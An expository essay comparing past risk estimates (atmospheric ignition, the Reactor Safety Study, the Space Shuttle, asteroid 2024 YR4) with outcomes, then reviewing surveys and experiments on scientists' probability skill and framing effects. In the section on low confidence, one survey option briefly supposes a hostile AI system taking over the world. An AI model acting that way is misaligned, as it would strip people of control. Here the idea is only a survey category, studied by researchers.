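Scientists began estimating the chance of technological disasters in the 1940s, so some of their estimates are now old enough to compare with what happened. The estimates are easier to judge if the scientists recorded their method as well as their answer, because a bad calculation can still be followed by a good outcome.

### Igniting the atmosphere

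In 1942 a group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, worried that the explosion would heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The heat from that fusion might set off more fusion in the surrounding air, and the reaction might spread around the planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who went on to direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the problem to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men concluded that only further experiments could confirm that this would not happen. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that a chain reaction was very unlikely, and the project went ahead.

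Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the calculation in 1946, a year after the first test. They reasoned that fusion can spread only if newly heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they estimated this from the size of the nuclei and assumed that each reaction released the maximum possible energy, 17.7 million electronvolts. Hot air loses energy mainly through its electrons, which give off X-rays that pass through the air and escape.

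They found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter and fell to about 1.6 at over 100 billion degrees. That margin is thin, but Wiescher and Langanke say that a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, where fusion is far rarer.

Where Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were unsure of a quantity, they chose the more dangerous value, so most of their possible mistakes would have made the air look less safe than it was. The designers of the Castle Bravo test, who left lithium-7 out of their model, had no such safety margin. Even with this margin, the three physicists called a chain reaction unlikely rather than impossible, and asked for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory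 used a purpose-built accelerator to measure nitrogen fusion and found that the nuclei fuse less readily than the 1946 calculation had assumed.

In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reposted in 2020, Bethe also argued that nuclear reactions should be less frequent in the material around a bomb than in stars. Even in stars, he said, the reaction between protons and carbon is so slow that the Sun would take several million years to use up its carbon.

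The figure of three in a million, often quoted as the physicists' estimate of the chance of igniting the atmosphere, comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck about a conversation with Compton. The 1946 calculation contains no such probability. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation showed it to be "slightly less". Three in a million was therefore the most risk he would accept, though the wording makes it easy to mistake for an estimate.

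In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, made the number famous again by citing it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, a ninth as large, in an addendum to an interview with Bethe. Compton may never have used either number. In *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, published in Nautilus, Philip Ball doubts how much of Buck's interview took place, because many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

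Bethe replied to Dudley that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He was right about the physics. But in July 1945 nobody had measured the reaction, and a physicist who allowed for a mistake in the argument would have had to give ignition a probability slightly above zero.

The roughly 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere are weak evidence that the air was safe from ignition. If each had carried a three in a million chance of igniting it, the chance of getting through all of them would still have been over 99.8%. The measurements at Oak Ridge are much better evidence.

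### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission set out to estimate how often nuclear reactors would melt down. No commercial reactor of the type used in the United States had melted down. Even by 1975 these reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years, which by the 3/n rule was enough to exclude only meltdown rates above about 1.5% per reactor per year. Stephen Hanauer, an official at the commission, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

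Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, which took 60 people three years. It was published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over from the Atomic Energy Commission that year. The team combined two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows what could happen next as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and works backwards to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it.

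Suppose a reactor has an emergency cooling system with two pumps, either of which can cool the core, and one power supply. The system fails if both pumps fail or if the power fails. Each pump fails 1 time in 100 when needed, and the power fails 1 time in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the fault tree gives

P(both pumps fail) = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

P(cooling fails) ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0002

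The probabilities multiply where both parts must fail (an "and" gate). Where either failure is enough (an "or" gate), they nearly add, as long as they are small. Now suppose a large pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and that when the core melts, the containment building leaks early 1 time in 10. The event tree is then:

| After the pipe bursts | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
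| Cooling works | 0.001 × 0.9998 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Cooling fails, no early leak | 0.001 × 0.0002 × 0.9 | 1.8 in 10 million |
| Cooling fails, early leak | 0.001 × 0.0002 × 0.1 | 0.2 in 10 million |

The core melts in the last two rows, so this kind of accident melts it 2 times in 10 million reactor-years. Rasmussen's team traced thousands of such paths and added up the frequencies of those that ended in a melted core.

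The example also shows that the method is fragile when failures can share a cause. Suppose 1 in 10 pump failures has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a mechanic making the same mistake on each. The chance that both fail rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900, and the core melts six times as often. Each pump is as reliable as before, so testing each one separately would not reveal the difference.

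Rasmussen's team estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years and thought the true rate was within a factor of five of that. For 100 reactors, this means a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year. The team expected most melts to kill nobody. In the summary, it put the chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at one in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many people. The team conceded that nobody could prove its list of accidents complete, but thought it unlikely that it had missed one that would change the overall risk much.

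Critics attacked the study, and in 1977 the NRC asked seven specialists, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) endorsed fault trees and event trees, although one member doubted that these methods could show with high confidence that melts were much rarer than experience already implied. The group could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had handled shared causes of failure poorly, which probably lowered the estimate, but had also ignored operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which raised it. The reviewers were sure only that the study understated the uncertainty, and they couldn't say by how much. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed with an interviewer that the findings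 might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

Lewis and colleagues were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. They thought the summary, the part most people read, described the study poorly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later came to a similar view. In *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history, it wrote that the team had presented very low probabilities with more assurance than its limited data allowed.

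Some in the industry thought the estimate was too pessimistic. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply from a contractor, concluded that the estimate was most likely 12 times too high. It also concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, so the study's defenders and critics agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty.

In March 1979, six months after the Lewis report, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified this kind of accident, though their estimate of its probability was doubtful. They had found that small leaks and human errors contributed much of the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this.

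American power reactors have now run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with that one melt. At the study's central estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in that time is about 18%, so the record is compatible with the study. If the true rate were one-twelfth of that estimate, the chance would be under 2%. Exactly one melt is about twice as likely at the upper end of the study's range, 1 in 4,000, as at its central estimate.

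Worldwide, five large power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. If the rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of five or more independent meltdowns would be only about 0.4%. But one tsunami flooded the backup power for all three Fukushima reactors, so their meltdowns were not independent. Counting accidents instead of reactors gives three, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. Chernobyl also had a design that the study didn't cover. Including partial fuel melts in older gas-cooled and experimental reactors gives a higher rate, so even with a real record, the estimate depends on which reactors and events are counted.

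### The Space Shuttle

Engineers had counts of earlier rocket failures from which to estimate the Space Shuttle's risk, but NASA officials largely set those counts aside. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman joined the commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he described estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle that ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among management. Feynman noted that management's figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

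Estimates for the main engines differed in the same way. Managers gave a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer 1 in 10,000, and NASA's own engineers 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

A range safety officer found 121 failures among nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Many of these were early flights, when engineers were still finding design mistakes. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. Special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, he thought, but 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials answered that the shuttle carried people, so engineers had taken more care with it and its chance of success had to be close to 1. It was reasonable to adjust the base rate for this, but an improvement by a factor of thousands needed evidence. The 24 successful flights before Challenger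 were enough to rule out only failure rates above about 12%.

Challenger broke up because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals, so that the second would hold if the first failed. This was an "and" gate, since both seals had to fail, but cold weather stiffened both and so made both more likely to fail at once. Hot gas had already eroded seals on earlier flights. Because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, officials said the seals had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never intended the seals to erode, so any erosion showed that they didn't understand the joint. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them.

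NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and managers had grown used to it. When the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

This record is long enough to show which of the two estimates was closer. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing two or more shuttles would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. Feynman collected the engineers' estimates after the accident, when a high number was easier to give, so they may not show how good the engineers' judgement was beforehand. The count of earlier rockets doesn't have that problem, and it also supported the higher estimate.

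Even 1 in 100 was probably too low for the early flights. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts reassessed the risk of past flights with fault trees and event trees, using what the agency had since learned. They estimated it at about 1 in 10 for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In late December 2024, a telescope in Chile detected an asteroid that might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Astronomers named it 2024 YR4 and estimated it was 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. NASA's Center for Near Earth Object Studies put the chance of an impact at just over 1% in late January 2025. The estimate rose to 3.1% on 18 February, the highest ever for an asteroid of that size or larger, and then fell below 0.01% within a week.

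The astronomers used the same method throughout, although someone following the news could have thought they had raised an alarm and then changed their minds. Each observation of an asteroid's position has a small error, so a range of orbits fits the data. Astronomers project these orbits forward to the date of the possible impact, when the asteroid's possible positions form a long, thin strip. The probability of impact is the share of the strip that the Earth covers, with more weight on positions that fit the observations better.

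Suppose the strip is a million kilometres long, every position on it is equally likely, and the Earth covers 13,000 kilometres of it. The probability of impact is 1.3%. New observations then shorten the strip to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth still lies within it, the probability rises to about 3.3%, although the asteroid hasn't changed course. If more observations shorten the strip to 100,000 kilometres and the Earth is outside it, the probability falls to almost nothing.

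An asteroid's impact probability therefore usually collapses after rising to 3%. The rise doesn't mean that the earlier estimate of 1.3% was too low. In the example, there was a 40% chance that the Earth would still be inside the shorter strip, which would raise the probability to 3.3%, and a 60% chance that it would be outside, which would reduce the probability to zero. The average, weighted by those chances, is 0.4 × 3.3%, or 1.3%. If people could predict that an estimate would rise on average, the forecaster should have raised it already.

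Nobody can judge the estimate that 2024 YR4 had a 3.1% chance of hitting the Earth by whether it hits, since a miss was likely anyway. Astronomers trust the method behind the estimate because they have used it to predict the positions of many asteroids and then checked whether the asteroids were there. They have also predicted impacts. In October 2008 they found a small asteroid less than a day before it reached the Earth and calculated that it would come down over northern Sudan. It did, and searchers later found pieces of it in the desert.

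In the Reactor Safety Study, Rasmussen's team could check its failure rates for valves, but not whether it had listed every way a core could melt. Astronomers are less likely to miss something important when they predict an asteroid's path, because it depends on gravity and a few small, well-understood forces. They also know roughly how large their measurement errors are, so their stated uncertainty is reliable.

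### What remembered cases can teach

Analysts who estimate the risk that a complicated machine will fail tend to leave out some causes of failure, and these omissions distort the estimate more than errors in the numbers they include. They can measure the reliability of a seal or a pump fairly well, but cold weather or a flood can disable all the backups at once.

Institutions can also push an estimate down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes that some officials at its predecessor wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe. Feynman suspected that NASA's managers exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep their funding. An interest in the answer doesn't always bias the estimate, though. Teller wanted to build much larger bombs, but he and his co-authors made assumptions about the atmosphere that exaggerated the danger.

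None of these cases gives an error rate for experts in general. If an event happens, that can count heavily against an estimate of 1 in 100,000, but if it doesn't happen, that is hardly evidence at all. Even when the event happens, the estimate may have been reasonable. Suppose 1,000 analysts each study a different disaster and correctly give it a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening within ten years. If the disasters are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them happens. An inquiry into that disaster would find that an expert had called it very unlikely, but would not examine the other 999 estimates.

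People remember cases because they ended badly or make a good story. They know the Shuttle estimates because Challenger was lost, and many know about Italian earthquake scientists only because a court tried several of them after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. A fair test would collect every estimate a group of experts made over some period, regardless of outcome, and compare them with what happened. The reactor record comes closest to this because it includes the reactors that never melted down.

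## What surveys of scientists show about their skill with probability

Surveys avoid one weakness of famous cases because everyone answers the same questions, whether or not a disaster follows. They rarely show whether a probability was right, since too little time has passed for most of the events to happen. Researchers can still check whether each scientist's answers are consistent, and can test scientists on problems with known solutions.

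### Volcanologists on their own volcanoes

Donovan and colleagues surveyed volcano observatories in 2011. Observatory staff monitor a volcano every day and officially advise the government about it, so their probability estimates matter in a crisis. Each respondent named a volcano they worked on. For the next 3, 30 and 300 years, they rated the likelihood of a major eruption on a seven-point scale from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely", then gave the chance as "1 in N". They also gave the number of years within which they thought a major eruption was certain, and the number within which it had at least a 50:50 chance. Finally, they rated their overall confidence in these estimates.

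Ninety-five scientists answered these questions, but 21 of them gave no "1 in N" chances. Donovan and colleagues compared each person's answers and found that 50 of the 70 they analysed, or 71%, contradicted themselves somewhere. Some people appear in more than one row of this table:

| Contradiction | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Higher chance of an eruption within 3 years than within 30 | 10 |
| Higher chance within 30 years than within 300 | 3 |
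| Longer wait for a 50:50 chance than for certainty | 18 |
| "1 in N" chances disagree with the date of certainty | 38 |
| "1 in N" chances disagree with the 50:50 date | 37 |

Most respondents were consistent as long as they stayed with "1 in N", but inconsistencies appeared when they switched from chances to years. Donovan and colleagues give the example of a scientist who gives a 1 in 10 chance of an eruption within 300 years but a 50:50 chance within 20. These answers are incoherent because the 300-year chance can't be lower than the 20-year one.

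If the volcano is equally likely to erupt in any year, those two answers imply eruption rates that differ by a factor of about 100. With a 50:50 chance of staying quiet for 20 years, its chance of staying quiet for 15 such periods in a row, or 300 years, is about 1 in 33,000. An eruption within 300 years is then practically certain. If the chance of an eruption within 300 years is instead 1 in 10, it would take almost 2,000 years for the chance to rise to 50:50. An official would hear one answer or the other depending on which question they asked.

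When scientists' probabilities and dates for an eruption disagreed, the probabilities were usually lower than the dates implied. This was true of 31 of the 38 whose probabilities contradicted the date by which they thought an eruption was certain, and 32 of the 37 whose probabilities contradicted their 50:50 date. Donovan and colleagues suggest that scientists may have been reluctant to write "1 in 1" for a 300-year period, even though they were willing to name a date for certainty. We can't tell from the survey which answer was closer to the truth.

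### From 3 years to 30

To judge the "1 in N" answers, it helps to know how a probability should grow with time. Suppose a volcano has a 10% chance of erupting in any 3-year period, regardless of what happened before. Its chance of staying quiet for 3 years is 90%. Thirty years contain ten such periods, and the volcano has to stay quiet through all of them, so

P(eruption within 30 years) = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

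In general, if p is the probability for 3 years, the probability for T years is 1 − (1 − p)^(T/3). This gives:

| Within 3 years | Within 30 years | Within 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | Over 99.99% |

Fourteen of 71 volcanologists gave a 30-year chance that was ten times their 3-year chance. Ten others doubled their 3-year chance, and five multiplied it by five. Multiplying by ten works well in the top row, where the chances are small, but in the bottom row it turns 10% into 100%, which is far too high.

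Any of these rules may be reasonable, because real volcanoes don't have to erupt at a constant rate. If magma is moving under a volcano now, most of the danger may lie in the next few years, and a 10% chance within 3 years could reasonably go with 20% within 30. A volcano that has just erupted may need decades to build up pressure again, so its chance of erupting could grow faster than the constant-rate rule implies. Donovan and colleagues couldn't tell which respondents had such reasons, but they suspected that many had anchored on their first number, scaling it up by a convenient factor to get the later ones.

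Fourteen people gave the same chance for all three periods, which makes sense for those who wrote "1 in 1" each time. However, at least eight gave a lower chance, such as 1 in 10, for 3, 30 and 300 years alike. Donovan and colleagues counted such answers as consistent because the chance never falls as the period gets longer. But taken literally, these answers mean that if the volcano stays quiet for 3 years, it has no chance of erupting in the following 297. The figure of 71% therefore misses some people who probably hadn't thought through what their numbers meant.

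It may also include some who misread a question. Most of the respondents who gave a lower chance for 30 years than for 3 gave a high chance for 3 years, a low one for 30 and a high one for 300. They may have thought the 30-year question was about another eruption, after the one they expected soon. About half of them made the same reversal on the verbal scale, so the "1 in N" format wasn't the cause. Distinguishing mistakes in arithmetic from those caused by poorly worded questions requires experiments that randomly assign the wording.

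All 95 respondents used the verbal scale, and they were more consistent with it than with numbers, but it conveyed much less information. For the 3-year period, the numbers corresponding to neighbouring points at the low end overlapped across several orders of magnitude, so one scientist's "extremely unlikely" could mean a higher probability than another's next point up. Part of this spread is unavoidable, because a seven-point scale has too few points to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. It is also easier to be consistent on such a scale, because slightly contradictory estimates can fall on the same point.

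Respondents' level of education made no detectable difference to any of these results, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. It also covers only monitored volcanoes and people who could answer in English, French, Italian or Spanish. Respondents answered informally, with no evacuation depending on the result, and some might have taken more care in a real emergency.

### Problems with known answers

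Researchers can test skill more directly by asking questions that have correct answers. In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1982, first published in 1971), Tversky and Kahneman asked psychologists at two professional meetings to suppose that an experiment on 20 people had produced a statistically significant result (z = 2.23). The psychologists then estimated the probability that 10 more people, analyzed separately, would also give a significant result on a one-tailed test. Their median answer was 85%.

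The right answer is about 47%, assuming the true effect is exactly as large as the first experiment suggested. The z value is the measured effect divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. With half as many people, the standard error is √2 times as large, so the expected z for the new group is 2.23/√2, or about 1.58. A one-tailed test requires a z above 1.645 for significance. The new group's z is equally likely to fall above or below 1.58, so it will miss that threshold slightly more than half the time.

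Someone who makes this mistake expects a small sample to resemble the whole population closely. An engineer with the same expectation would put too much trust in 24 shuttle flights without an accident.

The original study is limited evidence. In *Should we believe in the “belief in the law of small numbers?”*, a review of a plan to replicate it, Syed (2023) complains that the original gave very few details about its method and participants, and that nobody seemed to have replicated it. The planned replication used members of the public, so it couldn't show whether psychologists still make the mistake. Better evidence about researchers comes from *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026), a review of 55 studies of how more than 15,000 researchers, clinicians, students and statisticians interpret statistical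 results. In one of these studies, 360 researchers published in leading journals predicted how much a p-value would vary if someone repeated an experiment, and their ranges were far too narrow. *Can we shift belief in the ‘Law of Small Numbers’?* (Bishop, Thompson and Parker, 2022) found that training improved people's judgements about samples.

The most common mistakes that Lytsy and colleagues found concern the p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real effect. Many researchers mistake it for the probability that there is no real effect. A significant result neither proves a hypothesis nor establishes how probable it is. In one study that asked about both points, only 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists got both right, about the same as doctoral students in medicine.

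Some of these tests exaggerate the problem. A popular questionnaire about confidence intervals consists of six statements, all false according to its designers, and only about 2% of 562 Dutch students and researchers rejected all six. In *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016) objected that agreeing with some of the statements doesn't show a misunderstanding, and that the lack of true statements may itself have produced the poor result. Lytsy and colleagues also found studies that treated a wrong answer as correct.

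Confusing two conditional probabilities can do more harm in a clinic. In *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues (2023) asked French-speaking medical students and doctors how likely a patient with a positive COVID-19 test was to be infected. The test detected 90% of infections and cleared 99% of uninfected people. The answer also depends on how common the infection is. If 40 of 10,000 people tested are infected, about 36 of them test positive, but so do about 100 of the 9,960 uninfected people. Only 36 of the 136 people who test positive, or about 26%, are infected.

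Of the 681 survey participants who tried the problem, 15% came within five percentage points of the right answer. More than a third answered about 90%. They gave the probability that an infected person tests positive instead of the probability that a person who tests positive is infected. Participants with more training in mathematics or research did no better on this problem.

A volcanologist can make the same mistake with a warning sign. If 90% of major eruptions follow a burst of small earthquakes, it doesn't follow that 90% of such bursts lead to a major eruption. That probability depends on how many bursts are not followed by a major eruption, which may be most of them when major eruptions are rare.

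### How scientists rate their own skill

Scientists' poor probability estimates would do less damage if they knew which ones were poor. On the problem about the COVID-19 test, the median confidence was 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, although 85% of the answers were wrong. On 12 other claims, about vaccine efficacy and p-values, participants were overconfident, but their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. Their median confidence was 88 for correct answers and 67 for incorrect ones. Lakhlifi and colleagues found that this gap was smaller for the stronger participants. It was less than half as large among people who got eight claims right as among those who got three right.

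Donovan and colleagues found that the volcanologists' confidence was almost unrelated to the consistency of their answers. The average confidence rating was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings correlated with only one kind of contradiction, between the "1 in N" chances and the 50:50 date, and only weakly. Because there were several kinds to check, that correlation could easily be luck.

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, looked at how well experts expected to do in general, rather than on particular answers. They held six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and the control of plant and animal diseases. The experts first described their experience to one another, then privately scored themselves and everyone else from 0 to 10 on how well each person would do on questions in their field. The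 organizers could look up the answers, but the experts were unlikely to know them.

The experts agreed closely about who was good. Their scores for themselves correlated at 0.85 with the average scores their colleagues gave them, and the correlation was strong even in workshops where most people had just met and had heard each person's career described for only about a minute. More experienced people received higher scores. But colleagues' scores were a poor guide to accuracy, and none of their correlations with accuracy was statistically significant, before or after the experts discussed their answers.

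The case against reputation is slightly weaker than the lack of significant correlations suggests, because each workshop had only 13 to 25 people and even a useful correlation could have missed significance. After discussion, the better-regarded experts were somewhat more accurate in five of the six workshops. The average correlation between reputation and accuracy across all six, with more weight on the larger workshops, was about 0.2. That would account for only about 4% of the differences in accuracy between people, so choosing an adviser by reputation is probably a little better than choosing at random.

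Burgman and colleagues did not report how well the scores experts gave themselves predicted their accuracy. These scores were so close to the ones their colleagues gave them that they were probably also weak guides, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm this. The questions also tested best guesses about facts, and someone who is good at those may still be bad at judging a chance of 1 in 10,000.

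*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a later study of 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef, also found no clear differences in accuracy or calibration by age, title or type of employer. Participants who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated than those who had published nothing.

In other studies, self-ratings predicted performance better, at least among people with similar backgrounds. *Human Cognitive Neuroscience as It Is Taught* reports a test of brain researchers' knowledge of technical methods, together with how expert they considered themselves. The table gives average scores by the subject of their first degree:

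| First degree | "Expert" | "Sort of expert" | "No expert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| Biology | 83% | 79% | 71% |
| Psychology | 79% | 70% | 58% |

Within each row, people who rated themselves higher scored higher. But self-described non-experts with methods degrees scored higher than self-described experts from biology and psychology. People seem to judge themselves against those they trained with, so a self-rating is hard to interpret without knowing that comparison group. A panel drawn from all three groups that gave more weight to its self-described experts would sometimes favour the weaker members.

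Fields may also differ in how modest they expect people to be. In *Experts' and Novices' Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines*, physicists estimated their knowledge of their discipline at 13% on average, while psychologists estimated theirs at 29%. This gap is unlikely to mean that psychologists know more than twice as much of their subject as physicists do. The survey covered knowledge in general, and nobody tested the participants to check their estimates.

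Health researchers often ask people to rate their own numeracy, meaning skill with numbers, percentages and risks, instead of testing it, because a test takes longer and people dislike it. According to *Understanding Health Risk Comprehension*, self-ratings are an inadequate substitute. They were related to test scores, but the scores also predicted how well people understood a health risk in ways that self-ratings did not. In *Health numeracy skills of medical students*, new medical students rated their numeracy higher than new sociology students rated theirs, but scored no better. A statistics course then raised the medical students' self-ratings but not their scores. The test was easy enough for many students to get nearly everything right, so it could have missed improvement among the strongest students.

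There is little direct evidence about how well scientists judge their own skill with probability. The available studies test medical statistics, factual guesses or laboratory methods, and most cover a single profession. No survey has asked scientists in many fields to rate their command of probability and then tested the same people on forecasts of uncommon events. Without one, nobody knows whether a physicist who claims to be good with probability deserves more trust than a biologist who claims the same.

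### Low confidence and refusing to answer

AI researchers have given some of the lowest confidence ratings. A survey sent to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 received 75 replies. Respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, meaning one that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. They then divided the probability among five explanations, including a hostile AI system that takes over the world and a war that AI made worse, and a sixth option for anything else. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (answered at random) to 6 (as sure as they would be about a fair die).

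This doesn't show that the respondents were bad at probability. Nobody can test their answers, and a person with excellent judgement might also choose 2 on such a hard question. The respondents said they weren't sure, but they held definite opinions and disagreed strongly with one another. Treating all six options as equally likely would have meant giving each about 17%, but nearly all of them gave 10% or less to at least one option, and every option got at least 70% from somebody.

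Some researchers won't give a number at all. The AI survey allowed for this by asking people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. Among the volcanologists, 21 of 95 gave no "1 in N" chances, and some explained that the uncertainty was too high. This is puzzling if a probability is a credence, because a credence is meant to express uncertainty. But a scientist may reasonably worry that officials who receive "1 in 200" won't realize the number might change tenfold after an afternoon's reading.

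Others may object in principle to assigning probabilities to single events. Donovan and colleagues quote the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who wrote in 1991 that "Probability theory is about frequencies, not about single events." Training in arithmetic wouldn't change the mind of a volcanologist who takes this frequentist view. They could already be very good at probability and get the COVID-19 problem right at once, since it concerns a large group of patients.

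Nobody interviewed the 21 volcanologists, so it isn't known how many had such objections. Nine of them named a number of years within which they thought an eruption had at least a 50:50 chance. That is a probability for a single event, so these nine can't have objected to all such probabilities. Donovan and colleagues think the nine may have found it easier to imagine a length of time than a chance of "1 in N". The other 12, about 13% of the 95, gave no number in either form, so the paper's figure of around 20% for those unwilling to give any numerical estimate is a little too high.

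Men were also more willing to answer than women. Their odds of giving "1 in N" chances were three times as high. This could reflect a difference in confidence, in the jobs that men and women held at the observatories, or in what they expected to happen if they were wrong. The survey data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they provide no evidence that the people who answered were more skilled.

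In the workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran, only one of 124 participants refused to share their estimates. Participants could give a lowest and a highest value as well as a best guess, and could say how confident they were that the range contained the truth. That may have reassured people who would have been reluctant to give a single number. The comparison with the volcanologists is loose, though, because these experts had agreed to attend a workshop on making estimates and the questions had known answers.

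Refusals can also distort survey results. Suppose 100 scientists study equally dangerous volcanoes, and 20 of them decline to give a probability because their evidence conflicts. The other 80 have clearer evidence and give similar numbers. Anyone who sees only those 80 numbers will think the scientists agree more than they do.

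## Experiments on how the question changes the answer

The volcanologists often contradicted themselves when they switched from chances to years. But they all answered the same questions, so Donovan and colleagues could not separate the effect of the wording from other influences on the answers. Experimenters can isolate that effect by changing the question while keeping the facts fixed. A change in the answer caused by the wording or format alone is called a framing effect. Some framing effects are small, but in one experiment, asking the question in a new way reduced the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by a factor of 750,000.

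### Percentages and odds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity for experts and superforecasters (generalists chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments). Alongside it, the institute surveyed 912 members of the public, who answered in percentages. All were college graduates, largely from the UK and US, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results.

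The institute later went back to the same group and asked for odds. It first showed them about ten known probabilities, such as a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes a US president. Respondents then filled in X in "1 in X". The median answers were:

| Event by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, after the examples | Reduction |
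|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

The institute's research director discussed these results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He suspects that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000.

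People answering on a percentage scale may anchor on the numbers it brings to mind and adjust too little, which makes their answers too high. Most people use whole percentages, and the smallest above zero is 1%. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but possible might write 1% or 2% without asking whether 0.001% would be closer. Some surveys don't allow an answer below 1%. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* points out that the lowest option in a 2015 survey was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance". A respondent who thought the risk was one in a million had to choose a number 10,000 times higher.

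The examples may anchor answers too low. Respondents can compare extinction with the lightning and president examples to decide where it belongs on the list, and those who want to express "very unlikely" will look near the bottom. When Karger's team removed the lowest examples in a follow-up, several respondents chose the lowest number left. Karger couldn't tell whether they were badly calibrated or just wanted to say that the risk was very low.

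The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested two ways to find out. One was to keep the examples but write them as percentages, so that the chance of dying from lightning became 0.0003%. The other was to keep the odds but use only fairly common events, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If estimates fell in the first version but not in the second, the examples would be responsible.

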